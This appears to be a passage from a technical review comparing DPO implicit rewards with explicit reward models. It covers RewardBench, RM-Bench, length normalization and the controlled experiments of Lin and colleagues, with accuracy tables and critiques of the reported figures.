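The Safety results fit less well. In 490 of the section's 740 pairs, the better answer is a refusal or another harmless reply, which is probably shorter than the harmful answer it is paired with. If it always is, a scorer that picked the shorter answer every time would get about two thirds of the section right. Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO lost 48.7 points without its reference model, so it scored at most 51.3% that way.

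The Chat results also count against this explanation. In the easiest Chat pairs, GPT-4 Turbo's answers are usually much longer than the Alpaca 7B answers they are compared with. In one pair that Lambert and colleagues considered for the benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo gives a cookie recipe with an ingredient list and ten numbered steps, while Alpaca gives a single paragraph. A scorer with a strong length penalty should prefer Alpaca almost every time, but most models lost only a few points on Chat, and the Qwen models improved.

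These results would make more sense if the reference-free scores were averages per token. Lambert and colleagues mention that evaluators could normalize such scores but do not specify how. Averaging removes the direct penalty on length and can favour long answers, because later tokens are often easier to predict. That would help GPT-4 Turbo's answers in Chat, but also long harmful answers against short refusals in Safety. That the scores were averaged is only an inference from the pattern of results.

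With a reference, the Qwen models scored only 53.6 to 62.3 on Chat on the leaderboard, close to chance, even though their own probabilities evidently separate good answers from bad ones quite well. One possible cause is a mismatched reference. If the reference model used for scoring gave polished answers a higher probability than the true starting model did, those answers would get lower implicit rewards. That would hurt accuracy on Chat, where the polished answer is usually better, and help on Chat Hard, where it is often the wrong one. The Qwen scores fit this pattern, since using the reference raised them by about 30 points on Chat Hard. Confirming this explanation would require knowing which model Qwen's developers started from.

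### Later evaluations with a missing reference

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a later benchmark that tests whether reward models' scores reflect small errors and not style, also includes DPO models. When a reference model is unavailable, the benchmark sets its probability to 1 for every answer. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the score is just the policy's log-probability, with its full penalty for longer answers.

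Liu and colleagues also measured how much this lowers accuracy. They scored four DPO models from Ai2's Tulu 2.5 series both ways. The four were trained on different preference datasets, all with Tulu 2 13B as the reference model.

| Training data | With reference | Without reference | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 62.1 | 54.4 | −7.7 |
| StackExchange | 59.9 | 53.6 | −6.3 |
| Nectar | 58.8 | 44.6 | −14.2 |
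| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 57.5 | 47.8 | −9.7 |

These drops in accuracy are large enough to reverse the comparison with explicit reward models. Each DPO model is compared with a classifier trained on the same preference data. The DPO model beats its classifier on all four datasets with the reference and loses on all four without it. A low score for a DPO model scored without its reference is therefore weak evidence that DPO learned a poor reward.

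The scores without a reference model are also close to what length alone would produce. RM-Bench has three versions of every answer. In the chat section, the short version averages about 40 tokens, the long one 350 to 400, and the formatted one 420 to 490. The benchmark compares every version of the correct answer with every version of the wrong one, so a scorer that always chose the shorter answer would have an overall accuracy near 50%.

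Two DPO models with published RM-Bench scores have opposite length biases. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct is more accurate when the wrong answer has the more elaborate style (69.4%) than when the correct answer does (57.5%). Tulu-2-DPO-13B has the more common bias, with 37.7% accuracy when the wrong answer is more elaborate and 86.9% when the correct one is.

*Reward Auditor* found a similar contrast after rewriting RM-Bench's chat answers to be longer. SOLAR's confidence in the better answer fell by 0.77 standard deviations, the largest drop among the 26 reward models in the audit. Tulu's fell by only 0.09, which was not statistically significant. A missing or mismatched reference model could make a DPO model as sensitive to length as SOLAR, but so could its training data, and these results are not enough to tell which is responsible.

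### Normalizing the implicit reward by length

Im and colleagues, whose paper appeared in July 2026, keep the reference and correct for length directly. For a DPO model, length normalization divides the log-ratio by the number of tokens in the answer, $|y|$:

$$r_{\text{norm}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

Dividing the log-ratio by answer length can change which answer ranks higher. If a 100-token answer has a log-ratio of −30 and a 300-token answer has −75, the ordinary implicit reward is higher for the short answer. Per token, the log-ratios are −0.30 and −0.25, so the normalized reward is higher for the long one.

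Their training method, N-DPO, uses normalized probabilities in the DPO loss and adds a penalty against likelihood displacement. With $\bar\pi(y|x) = \pi(y|x)^{1/|y|}$ for the length-normalized probability, the penalty is

$$\lambda\left(\log \frac{\bar\pi(y^+|x) + \bar\pi(y^-|x)}{\bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x) + \bar\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)^2$$

It is zero when the two answers together keep the normalized probability they started with, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The model can still learn the preference by moving probability from the rejected answer to the chosen one. Ordinary DPO can also lower the probability of both answers, and the lost probability then goes to answers not in the training data.

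A small number of tokens cause most of this displacement. In the Mistral run with ordinary DPO, about 5% of tokens fell in log-probability by more than 2, and they account for roughly two thirds of the net decline. Many of them are full stops, line breaks and common words such as "the". The largest drop for a single token was 23 in Mistral and 57 in OLMo, enough to outweigh a mild preference spread over hundreds of other tokens. N-DPO reduced the largest drop to 28 in OLMo but increased it to 40 in Mistral.

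### Ranking accuracy in the 2026 experiments

Im and colleagues trained three models on UltraFeedback (UF) and measured accuracy with the length-normalized reward. They tested on held-out UltraFeedback pairs and on two datasets they did not train on, Anthropic's HH-RLHF (HH) and Nvidia's HelpSteer2 (HS). The comparison includes no explicit reward model.

Besides DPO and N-DPO, the table includes four methods. SimPO uses the policy's length-normalized probabilities with no reference model, and N-SimPO adds the new penalty to it. DPO+SFT and DPOP add terms to DPO that push up the probability of chosen answers.

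| Method | Mistral UF | Mistral HH | Mistral HS | Llama UF | Llama HH | Llama HS | OLMo UF | OLMo HH | OLMo HS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 80.7 | 55.1 | 66.2 | 74.7 | 59.6 | 68.2 | 71.1 | 53.3 | 64.1 |
| N-DPO | 94.3* | 81.9* | 56.3* | 77.2 | 58.7 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 54.6 | 64.3 |
| SimPO | 82.1 | 57.2 | 64.3 | 76.2 | 57.0 | 67.2 | 60.2 | 55.5 | 53.7 |
| N-SimPO | 82.1 | 56.8 | 63.3 | 75.8 | 57.6 | 68.0 | 65.1 | 55.7 | 56.8 |
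| DPO+SFT | 53.2 | 51.0 | 59.1 | 37.7 | 46.9 | 32.0 | 59.1 | 51.9 | 66.2 |
| DPOP | 72.7 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 61.9 | 59.3 | 55.2 | 67.0 | 54.9 | 56.0 |

The three figures marked with an asterisk look like a misprint. The first matches N-DPO's score on AlpacaEval, a test of writing quality, and another table in the paper lists N-DPO's accuracy with Mistral as 83 to 85%. The row may be shifted one column to the right, in which case the UltraFeedback figure would be 81.9 and the HH-RLHF figure 56.3, both close to the results for DPO and SimPO.

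With that row excluded, N-DPO is 2 to 3 points more accurate than DPO on UltraFeedback. Outside the training data, its only large gain is with Llama on HelpSteer2, where accuracy rises from 68.2% to 75.0%. On HH-RLHF, it is about a point more accurate than DPO with OLMo and about a point less accurate with Llama.

All the DPO models are 15 to 26 points less accurate on HH-RLHF than on UltraFeedback. Some of this gap comes from disagreement among the HH-RLHF annotators. Without an explicit reward model trained on the same data for comparison, it is unclear how much of the rest is specific to implicit rewards.

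With Mistral and Llama, SimPO ranks UltraFeedback pairs slightly more accurately than DPO, although it uses no reference model. It did much worse with OLMo, which Im and colleagues found difficult to train with SimPO. The Mistral and Llama results show that an implicit reward can work without a reference model if the policy was also trained without one. The large drops in accuracy on RewardBench and RM-Bench came from removing a reference model that the policy had been trained with.

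The experiments show less about length normalization itself, because every accuracy in the table uses the normalized reward and none uses ordinary scoring of the same models. N-DPO also trains on normalized probabilities while DPO does not, so part of its lead may come from a closer match between training and scoring. Im and colleagues tested length-normalized DPO without the penalty, but they report only its effect on writing quality. They also chose the training settings by writing quality, so other settings might have ranked answers more accurately.

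## The first controlled comparison, September 2024: same data, same base models, shifted tests

In September 2024, Lin and colleagues published the first experiments designed to separate the effect of reward type from other differences between leaderboard models. They trained an explicit reward model and a DPO model from the same starting model on the same preference pairs, then measured how accurately each ranked the answers in pairs from other sources. They ran the DPO training themselves, so they also had the correct reference model for every implicit reward.

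On held-out pairs from the training source, implicit and explicit rewards were about equally accurate on average. On pairs from other sources, the explicit reward model was about 3 points more accurate. The gap between matched classifiers and DPO models on RewardBench's Prior Sets was far larger, at roughly 20 points, but those models had also learned from different data.

### Models and data

Lin and colleagues started with three models: the instruction-tuned versions of Google's Gemma-2B and Gemma-7B, and a version of Mistral-7B that Hugging Face had fine-tuned on example conversations. They trained each one both with DPO and as a reward model, separately on UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. They report averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

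They trained each model on one dataset, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Three of the six datasets were used only for testing.

| Dataset | Pairs | Answers | Labels | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 340,000 | Several language models, on prompts from existing collections | GPT-4 | Training and testing |
| Chatbot Arena | 22,000 | Pairs of chatbots that visitors to a website compared, April to June 2023 | People | Training and testing |
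| HH-RLHF | 115,000 | Anthropic's Claude, in conversations of several turns | People | Training and testing |
| Nectar | 365,000 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B | GPT-4 | Testing |
| WebGPT | 13,000 | People and models with web access, on questions from the forum "Explain Like I'm Five" | People | Testing |
| Summarization | 92,000 | Summaries, mostly of Reddit posts | People | Testing |

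The shifts between these datasets vary a lot in size. Summarizing a Reddit post is a different task from chatting, and WebGPT's questions call for long factual explanations. Nectar is closer to the training data because it takes some of its prompts from UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. A model trained on either one may be tested on prompts from its training data, paired with new answers.

### Choosing the training settings

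A fair comparison needs good settings for both methods, because poor tuning can lower a model's accuracy by several points however it computes its reward. Lin and colleagues tried different values for the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the model's weights, and for the number of epochs, or passes through the training data. For DPO they also varied β.

They tuned hyperparameters on UltraFeedback with the two Gemma models. For the explicit reward model, they tried learning rates of 1e-6, 5e-6 and 1e-5. For DPO, they tried learning rates of 5e-7, 1e-6 and 5e-6, and β values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. Both searches covered one to three epochs. They used the settings with the best in-distribution accuracy for all the other datasets and for Mistral.

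Their published results for the explicit version of Gemma-7B cover six settings:

| Epochs | Learning rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.1 | **81.4** | 80.8 |
| 2 | 81.2 | 80.9 | 80.0 |

For DPO on the same model they cover twelve:

| Epochs | β = 0.03, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | β = 0.03, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ | β = 0.1, rate 1 × 10⁻⁶ | β = 0.1, rate 5 × 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.1 | 80.0 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
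| 2 | **80.5** | 80.2 | 79.2 | 79.9 |
| 3 | 79.7 | 79.1 | 80.4 | 78.7 |

The chosen settings were one epoch of training for the explicit reward models, and two epochs with β = 0.03 for the DPO models. Training an explicit reward model on about 100,000 UltraFeedback pairs took roughly 12 hours on an A100 GPU for a 2B model and 36 for a 7B model. DPO took about twice as long because of the second epoch.

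Five of the six settings for the explicit reward model beat the best DPO setting, so DPO's lower accuracy on UltraFeedback is probably not due to a poor choice of settings within this range. DPO was also somewhat more sensitive to its settings, with results varying by 2.4 points, compared with 1.4 for the explicit model.

The search compared settings only on held-out UltraFeedback pairs, so the settings it selected may not be the best for ranking pairs unlike those in UltraFeedback. A second pass over the data can help a model fit its training source while making it less accurate elsewhere, and only the DPO models had a second pass.

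### Results for all three base models

The table gives every result from the main experiment. Out-of-distribution figures are averages over the five datasets that a model did not train on. The ± values are standard deviations across seeds, and each gap is explicit accuracy minus implicit accuracy.

| Model | Training data | In-dist. explicit | In-dist. implicit | Gap | Out-of-dist. explicit | Out-of-dist. implicit | Gap |
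|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Arena | 75.3 ± 0.6 | 74.6 ± 1.0 | +0.7 | 62.2 ± 0.2 | 59.2 ± 0.3 | +3.0 |
| Gemma-2B | HH-RLHF | 70.8 ± 0.5 | 70.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 | 64.1 ± 0.4 | 59.7 ± 0.7 | +4.4 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 77.5 ± 0.3 | 74.8 ± 0.5 | +2.7 | 65.6 ± 0.2 | 62.0 ± 0.9 | +3.6 |
| Gemma-7B | Arena | 79.1 ± 3.3 | 81.2 ± 3.7 | −2.1 | 65.3 ± 3.1 | 64.3 ± 1.4 | +1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | HH-RLHF | 71.7 ± 0.2 | 75.3 ± 1.7 | −3.6 | 68.3 ± 0.5 | 66.3 ± 1.0 | +2.0 |
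| Gemma-7B | UltraFeedback | 82.5 ± 0.4 | 79.9 ± 0.7 | +2.6 | 69.0 ± 0.4 | 67.7 ± 0.3 | +1.3 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena | 78.8 ± 0.5 | 81.1 ± 1.2 | −2.3 | 64.6 ± 0.3 | 62.6 ± 0.7 | +2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | HH-RLHF | 72.3 ± 0.1 | 70.7 ± 2.2 | +1.6 | 68.1 ± 0.1 | 63.2 ± 1.5 | +4.9 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 81.6 ± 0.4 | 81.7 ± 0.6 | −0.1 | 69.2 ± 0.3 | 66.4 ± 1.0 | +2.8 |

In-distribution, the nine gaps average −0.1, or practically zero, but some of the individual differences are real. On HH-RLHF, Gemma-7B's implicit reward was 3.6 points more accurate than its explicit one, while on UltraFeedback the explicit reward led by more than 2.5 points for both Gemma models. These gaps are several times larger than would be expected from variation between seeds. The two UltraFeedback results deserve some extra weight because Lin and colleagues tuned both methods on exactly those combinations of model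 and dataset.

On the out-of-distribution tests, the explicit reward model was more accurate in all nine cases. Its lead ranged from 1.0 to 4.9 points and averaged 2.8, consistent with the mean drop of 3% reported in the paper's abstract. The lead was at least three times its standard error across seeds in every case except Gemma-7B trained on Arena. There, the explicit model's accuracy varied so much between seeds that a 1-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

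Accuracy dropped much more when the test data changed than the two kinds of reward differed from each other. The explicit models fell from an average of 76.6% to 66.3%, and the implicit rewards fell from 76.7% to 63.5%, which left a gap of 2.8 points between them. Some of the drop may come from less consistent labels in the other datasets, which would affect both kinds of reward.

In-distribution accuracy was also a poor guide to which reward would do better on other datasets. In four of the nine cases, the implicit reward beat the trained reward model on held-out pairs from the training source but did worse on the other datasets. One of those leads, for Mistral on UltraFeedback, was only 0.1 points. The clearest reversal was Gemma-7B on HH-RLHF, where the implicit reward went from 3.6 points ahead to 2.0 points behind.

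### Does the gap shrink in larger models?

Averaged over the three training sets, the explicit reward model was more accurate than the implicit reward on shifted data by 3.7 points with Gemma-2B (64.0% vs. 60.3%) and by 1.4 points with Gemma-7B (67.5% vs. 66.1%). Moving to the larger model raised the implicit reward's accuracy by 5.8 points and the explicit model's by 3.6. If that trend continued, the gap would disappear in models not much larger than these.

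The Mistral-7B results suggest that size alone doesn't explain the small gap for Gemma-7B. Mistral-7B is about as large, and its explicit reward model was about as accurate on shifted data, at 67.3%. Yet that model beat DPO's implicit reward by 3.2 points, close to the gap for Gemma-2B.

The comparison within the Gemma family is also shaky. One of Gemma-7B's three results is the noisy one on Arena, and the scores that Lin and colleagues published for each test set suggest a smaller lead for Gemma-2B.

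### The exceptions, dataset by dataset

Those separate scores cover only Gemma-2B. Italics mark tests on held-out pairs from the training source, so the other 15 comparisons are out-of-distribution. (The gaps come from the unrounded scores.)

| Training data | Reward | UltraFeedback | HH-RLHF | WebGPT | Summarization | Nectar | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Explicit | 66.2 | 54.2 | 59.1 | 58.7 | 67.8 | *74.1* |
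| | Implicit | 67.0 | 52.4 | 58.6 | 55.2 | 68.8 | *72.9* |
| | Gap | −0.8 | +1.8 | +0.4 | +3.5 | −1.0 | *+1.3* |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 63.9 | *70.4* | 59.5 | 55.2 | 68.9 | 67.4 |
| | Implicit | 60.1 | *70.8* | 59.6 | 56.5 | 64.0 | 62.6 |
| | Gap | +3.8 | *−0.3* | −0.1 | −1.3 | +5.0 | +4.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | *77.7* | 58.0 | 62.2 | 62.5 | 69.7 | 74.4 |
| | Implicit | *74.2* | 56.8 | 57.3 | 60.6 | 65.4 | 71.1 |
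| | Gap | *+3.5* | +1.2 | +4.9 | +1.8 | +4.3 | +3.2 |

The implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model on four of the 15 shifted tests: UltraFeedback and Nectar after Arena training, and WebGPT and the summaries after HH-RLHF training. Its lead was never more than 1.3 points, and the WebGPT result was effectively a tie. The explicit model's leads were often much larger, reaching 5.0 points on Nectar after HH-RLHF training.

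The paper also reports that the explicit model won 95.2% of out-of-distribution experiments and 52.4% of in-distribution ones. The out-of-distribution figure very likely counts each training run once, by its average over all five shifted test sets, so it can be this high despite the four losses in 15. Counting every test set separately could not produce 95.2%, because four losses in 45 would leave the explicit model at 91% even if it had won every test with the other two base models.

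The two percentages correspond to 20 and 11 wins out of 21. Three models, three training sets and three seeds would make 27 runs, so some combinations may be missing. The 20 wins mean that the explicit model was nearly always better on average across several new datasets, but it lost on individual datasets more often than that figure suggests.

Lin and colleagues connect the exceptions to the size of the shift. They point out that Arena and Nectar are both chat datasets, and that the implicit reward lost the most when a model trained on HH-RLHF was tested on new prompts and new answers in Nectar or Arena. The rest of the table doesn't fit this explanation very well. Going from HH-RLHF conversations to summaries is a large change of task, yet the implicit reward was more accurate than the explicit model there. The shift between two chat datasets, UltraFeedback and Arena, is small judging by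 the scores, because the explicit model trained on UltraFeedback ranked Arena's pairs as accurately as the one trained on Arena itself. The implicit reward was still 3.2 points less accurate on that shift.

The choice of training data seems to matter at least as much. Models trained on each of the three datasets were tested on WebGPT, the summaries and Nectar, so their averages over these test sets are comparable.

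| Training data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | 61.9 | 60.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 61.2 | 60.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 64.8 | 61.1 |

Switching from Arena to the much larger UltraFeedback raised the explicit model's accuracy by 2.9 points and the implicit reward's by only 0.3. If this held for other models, explicit reward models would gain more from extra preference data than implicit rewards would. But the result comes from one small model, and the scores for individual test sets have no error bars.

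These scores also don't quite match the main results. On average, they put the explicit reward model ahead by 0.8, 2.4 and 3.1 points for the three training sets, or 2.1 overall, but the main table gives 3.0, 4.4 and 3.6 for the same model. The difference might come from separate training runs or from an average that weights the test sets unequally. If the lead for Gemma-2B is 2.1 points, the drop to 1.4 for Gemma-7B is no longer much of a trend.

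### Where the maximum drop of 7% comes from

The abstract by Lin and colleagues gives a mean drop of 3% and a maximum of 7%, but the largest gap in either table above is 5.0 points.

The 7% could be a relative drop, since Mistral-7B's deficit of 4.9 points after HH-RLHF training is 7.2% of the explicit model's 68.1% accuracy. But the mean drop is close to 3 only in points, and the average relative drop across the nine cases is 4.2%, which counts against this reading. In points, the nearest match is a gap of 6.9 on RewardBench, for Gemma-2B trained on HH-RLHF. The 7% might also come from the experiments that isolate one kind of shift, which the paper shows in a chart.

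The published numbers aren't enough to tell which of these it is. The first two both involve HH-RLHF, which also gave the explicit model its largest average lead in the main experiment. That lead was 3.8 points, compared with 2.6 for UltraFeedback and 2.0 for Arena. All the answers in HH-RLHF come from one company's models, while the other two datasets mix answers from many. Training on such a narrow range of writing could plausibly hurt the implicit reward more than the explicit one, but three datasets are too few to establish that.

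### Changing only the prompts or only the answers

Lin and colleagues tested prompt shifts and response shifts separately with Gemma-2B, using the settings from the earlier search, to see whether either alone was enough to cause a gap.

The prompt shift went from summaries of Reddit posts to summaries of news articles, with the same labellers for both. This rules out a change in their standards, which could otherwise look like a failure to generalize.

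The response shift used two sets of new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts, one from Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the other from a Llama 3 8B model trained with iterative DPO. GPT-4 labelled both sets using the same procedure as UltraFeedback's creators.

The implicit reward was less accurate than the explicit reward model under both shifts. Lin and colleagues plot the accuracies and describe DPO's only as consistently lower.

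Gemma-2B's explicit reward model already led its implicit one by 2.7 points on ordinary UltraFeedback pairs. If its lead is larger on the Llama answers, only the increase can be attributed to the change in answers.

The prompt shift also changes the answers, because in summarization the prompt contains the text to summarize and a good summary reuses many of its words. Replacing Reddit posts with news articles therefore changes the names, vocabulary and style of both. Since both tests change the wording of the answers, neither shows whether unfamiliar prompts would reduce accuracy if that wording stayed the same.

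### RewardBench after controlled training

Lin and colleagues also ran their Gemma-2B models on the four newer sections of RewardBench.

| Training data | Reward | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arena | Explicit | 89.6 | 35.9 | 37.7 | 62.0 | 56.3 |
| | Implicit | 95.8 | 37.5 | 33.3 | 73.6 | 60.1 |
| HH-RLHF | Explicit | 89.3 | 40.4 | 74.1 | 70.3 | 68.5 |
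| | Implicit | 65.6 | 47.7 | 68.2 | 65.0 | 61.6 |
| UltraFeedback | Explicit | 95.8 | 46.6 | 52.4 | 83.0 | 69.4 |
| | Implicit | 93.8 | 39.1 | 50.5 | 71.7 | 63.8 |

The explicit model led by 6.9 points after HH-RLHF training and by 5.7 after UltraFeedback training. After Arena training, the implicit reward led by 3.8 points, which surprised Lin and colleagues. They suggest this may be because RewardBench has two chat sections and Arena also consists of chat.

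Chat explains only part of this, because the implicit reward's biggest advantage after Arena training was in Reasoning, at 11.6 points, although Arena is not a dataset of code or maths problems. After UltraFeedback training, the explicit model led in Reasoning by almost as much. Razin and colleagues later found that the implicit reward can match or beat the explicit one when the subject matter changes, but here the leader changed with the training set, even though the base model and test were the same. Lin and colleagues say the question needs further study because none of their training sets was built to test reasoning.

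The widest gap in the table is in the easy Chat section after HH-RLHF training, where the implicit reward was 23.7 points less accurate than the explicit model. The explicit model's leads on Nectar and Arena were also largest after HH-RLHF training, so it seems the implicit reward learned from that data was particularly inaccurate on answers written by other chatbots. But the implicit reward was 7.3 points more accurate than the explicit model in Chat Hard, where polished answers are often wrong.

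The Safety scores depended much more on the data than on the type of reward. After training on Arena, both models scored well below the 50% expected from guessing, so both tended to prefer harmful answers or needless refusals. After training on HH-RLHF, which includes judgements about harmlessness, they scored 74.1% and 68.2%. Each type of reward scored about 35 points higher with HH-RLHF than with Arena, while the two types differed by 2 to 6 points when trained on the same data.

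The implicit scores appear to come from only part of the benchmark. To two decimal places, all twelve match a whole number of correct answers out of 96 pairs in Chat, 128 in Chat Hard, 192 in Safety or 368 in Reasoning. Each of those totals is about a quarter of its section, which would happen if the evaluation ran on four processors and reported the results from one. This is an inference from the arithmetic, but all twelve scores are very unlikely to match by chance.

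If it is right, the averages for the implicit reward have a standard error of up to 2 points from the choice of pairs alone. The explicit reward model's leads of 5.7 and 6.9 points would probably remain in a full evaluation. The implicit reward's 3.8-point lead after Arena training might not, because it is only about twice its standard error.

### Labelling new training pairs with each reward

Lin and colleagues recommend combining iterative DPO with a separate explicit reward model, based on an experiment with Gemma-2B. They trained the model with DPO on UltraFeedback, then had it write eight answers to each of a new set of prompts. Either the explicit reward model or the DPO model's own implicit reward scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones became the chosen and rejected answers for another round of DPO. On AlpacaEval, an automatic test of how often a model's answers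 beat GPT-4's, the length-corrected win rate was 10.09% before these rounds. After two rounds it was 13.86% with explicit labels and 11.13% with implicit ones, and nearly all of the improvement came in the first round. The implicit reward still helped, but the gain was less than a third as large. The result covers a single small model and has no error bars, so it is weak evidence of how large the difference would be elsewhere.

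### Limits of the 2024 experiments

The main experiment covers three models from two families. None has more than 7 billion parameters, which was modest by 2024 standards. The tests of isolated shifts, RewardBench and iterative DPO all use Gemma-2B, which had the largest average gap of the three in the main experiment, so these tests may overstate how far behind the implicit reward would be in a larger model.

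The datasets are almost entirely in English, and no test isolates a change of language. Most of the pairs are chat, general instructions or summaries. The only maths and code in the evaluation come from RewardBench's Reasoning section, where which method was more accurate depended on the training data.

The most important limit on the comparison is probably that it reused settings chosen on UltraFeedback for Arena and HH-RLHF. Arena has about a fifteenth as many pairs as UltraFeedback, and HH-RLHF about a third as many, and the best learning rate and number of epochs often change with the data's size and noise. The reused settings did not obviously put DPO at a disadvantage in-distribution, since its implicit reward was on average slightly more accurate than the explicit model on both datasets. But Lin and colleagues chose every setting for accuracy on familiar pairs, so their experiments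 don't show whether a DPO model trained for one epoch, or with a higher β that keeps it closer to its reference model, would have lost less accuracy on unfamiliar pairs.

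## Later benchmarks: how DPO models fared on RM-Bench and after

In September 2024, Lin and colleagues found that explicit reward models were more accurate than DPO's implicit rewards on unfamiliar pairs. A month later, Liu and colleagues reported the opposite on their new benchmark, RM-Bench, where four DPO models ranked answers more accurately than four classifiers trained on the same preference data. Liu's team concluded that DPO models show "more potential in reward modeling".

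### How RM-Bench works

Many pairs in RewardBench set a strong model's answer against a weak model's, so a scorer can do well just by recognizing the strong model's style. In RM-Bench, GPT-4o writes both answers to most prompts, and one of them contains an error.

| Domain | Prompts | How the wrong answer arises |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 183 | GPT-4o adds a factual error to a correct answer, and people check the result |
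| Maths | 529 | GPT-4o answers several times and gets one wrong |
| Code | 228 | As for maths, with unit tests to find the faulty program |
| Safety, harmless requests | 157 | GPT-4o refuses after instructions to be overcautious |
| Safety, harmful requests | 284 | An uncensored version of Llama 3.1 8B gives a harmful answer |

(One table in the paper lists 129 chat prompts, but the published accuracies match 183.)

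The error in a wrong answer can be very small. In one chat pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong one says quantum entanglement. The classifier URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored them 4.48 and 4.47, respectively. Adding a closing remark about the paradoxes of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score to 4.66.

To measure this kind of bias, GPT-4o rewrites every answer in three styles: a short summary, a detailed plain text, and a detailed text with Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. Each prompt then has nine comparisons between a correct and a wrong answer, in three groups of three:

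- **Easy accuracy** covers the comparisons in which the correct answer has the more elaborate style.
- **Normal accuracy** covers those in which both answers have the same style.
- **Hard accuracy** covers those in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style.

A scorer that ignored content and always chose the more elaborate answer would get 100% on Easy and 0% on Hard. A bias toward elaborate answers therefore mostly raises Easy accuracy and lowers Hard accuracy, so Normal accuracy is the best measure of whether a scorer detects the error.

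### The head-to-head with classifiers

The comparison pairs each of the four Tulu 2.5 DPO models described earlier with a classifier from the same series, all with 13 billion parameters. The two models in each pair were trained on the same data but may have started from different checkpoints. Liu and colleagues don't say which checkpoint the classifiers started from or how carefully Ai2 tuned either method.

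These are the scores with the DPO models' reference model in use:

| Training data | Type | Average | Easy | Normal | Hard | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | DPO | 62.1 | 53.6 | 63.0 | 69.6 | 68.4 | 51.1 | 52.3 | 76.5 |
| | Classifier | 60.1 | 69.2 | 61.4 | 49.7 | 57.9 | 54.3 | 50.8 | 77.3 |
| StackExchange | DPO | 59.9 | 79.5 | 63.0 | 37.2 | 66.4 | 49.9 | 54.2 | 69.0 |
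| | Classifier | 56.9 | 86.7 | 60.3 | 23.7 | 58.8 | 51.0 | 51.9 | 65.9 |
| Nectar | DPO | 58.8 | 86.7 | 64.3 | 25.4 | 56.3 | 52.4 | 52.6 | 73.8 |
| | Classifier | 54.1 | 61.5 | 55.5 | 45.4 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 49.5 | 73.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | DPO | 57.5 | 82.8 | 60.2 | 29.5 | 64.9 | 52.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |
| | Classifier | 52.2 | 87.0 | 54.2 | 15.5 | 51.5 | 51.0 | 50.0 | 56.5 |

The DPO models lead by 2.0 to 5.3 points overall, mostly because of chat, where they lead by about 10 points on average. In maths and code, all eight models scored close to chance, between 47.8% and 54.3%, so these domains are poor evidence about which method is better.

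The safety averages hide large, opposite differences on harmful and harmless requests. After StackExchange training, the DPO model was 21.6 points more accurate than the classifier on harmful requests but 14.8 points less accurate on harmless ones. After Arena training, it was 12.8 points less accurate on harmful requests but 24.1 points more accurate on harmless ones. In all four pairs, the model that did better on harmful requests did worse on harmless ones. The two models in a pair seem to differ mainly in how much they favour refusals, and whether the DPO model or the classifier favours them more depends on the training data.

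### Possible reasons for the DPO models' lead

Liu and colleagues attribute the DPO models' lead to the reference model, because their accuracy drops sharply without it. This is weak evidence, because removing the reference model also brings back a penalty on long answers. The drop also doesn't explain why the probability ratio beats a classifier, which never had a reference model.

Resistance to style cues explains some of the results. On Hard comparisons, the DPO models trained on three of the four datasets lead by 13.5 to 19.9 points, but the one trained on Nectar trails by 20.0. The HH-RLHF model is also more accurate on Hard than on Easy, so it leans towards plain answers rather than ignoring style. More importantly, the DPO models have higher Normal accuracy in all four pairs, so something other than style must be helping them there. In chat, those leads are 6.2 points for StackExchange,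 11.3 for HH-RLHF, 15.5 for Nectar and 21.9 for Arena.

A probability ratio could in principle have an advantage on pairs that differ by only a few tokens. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so any text the two answers share before their first difference adds the same amount to both sums. The rewards differ only because of the changed word and its effect on the words after it. A classifier has to detect the same change in a single vector that represents the whole text, and URM's scores of 4.48 and 4.47 suggest that this signal can be faint.

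There are reasons to doubt that this matters much. A language model may well assign a higher probability to "superposition" than to "entanglement" after a mention of Schrödinger's cat, but so would the reference model, and the ratio keeps only what DPO training changed. The answers within each of RewardBench's code pairs also differ very little, yet the matched Gemma 7B models scored within about a point of each other on reasoning there. If the explanation is right, DPO's lead on RM-Bench should also be largest when both answers are short. This remains untested because Liu and colleagues publish the full grid of nine comparisons for only one model, a classifier outside the head-to-head.

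A simpler possibility is that the four classifiers were poor. They placed 23rd, 31st, 33rd and 35th of the 36 models in the full results, and GRM-Gemma-2B, a classifier with only 2 billion parameters, beat all of them with 60.8%. Another 13B classifier in the Tulu 2.5 series, trained on UltraFeedback, came last with 47.8%, while its 70B counterpart scored 62.8%.

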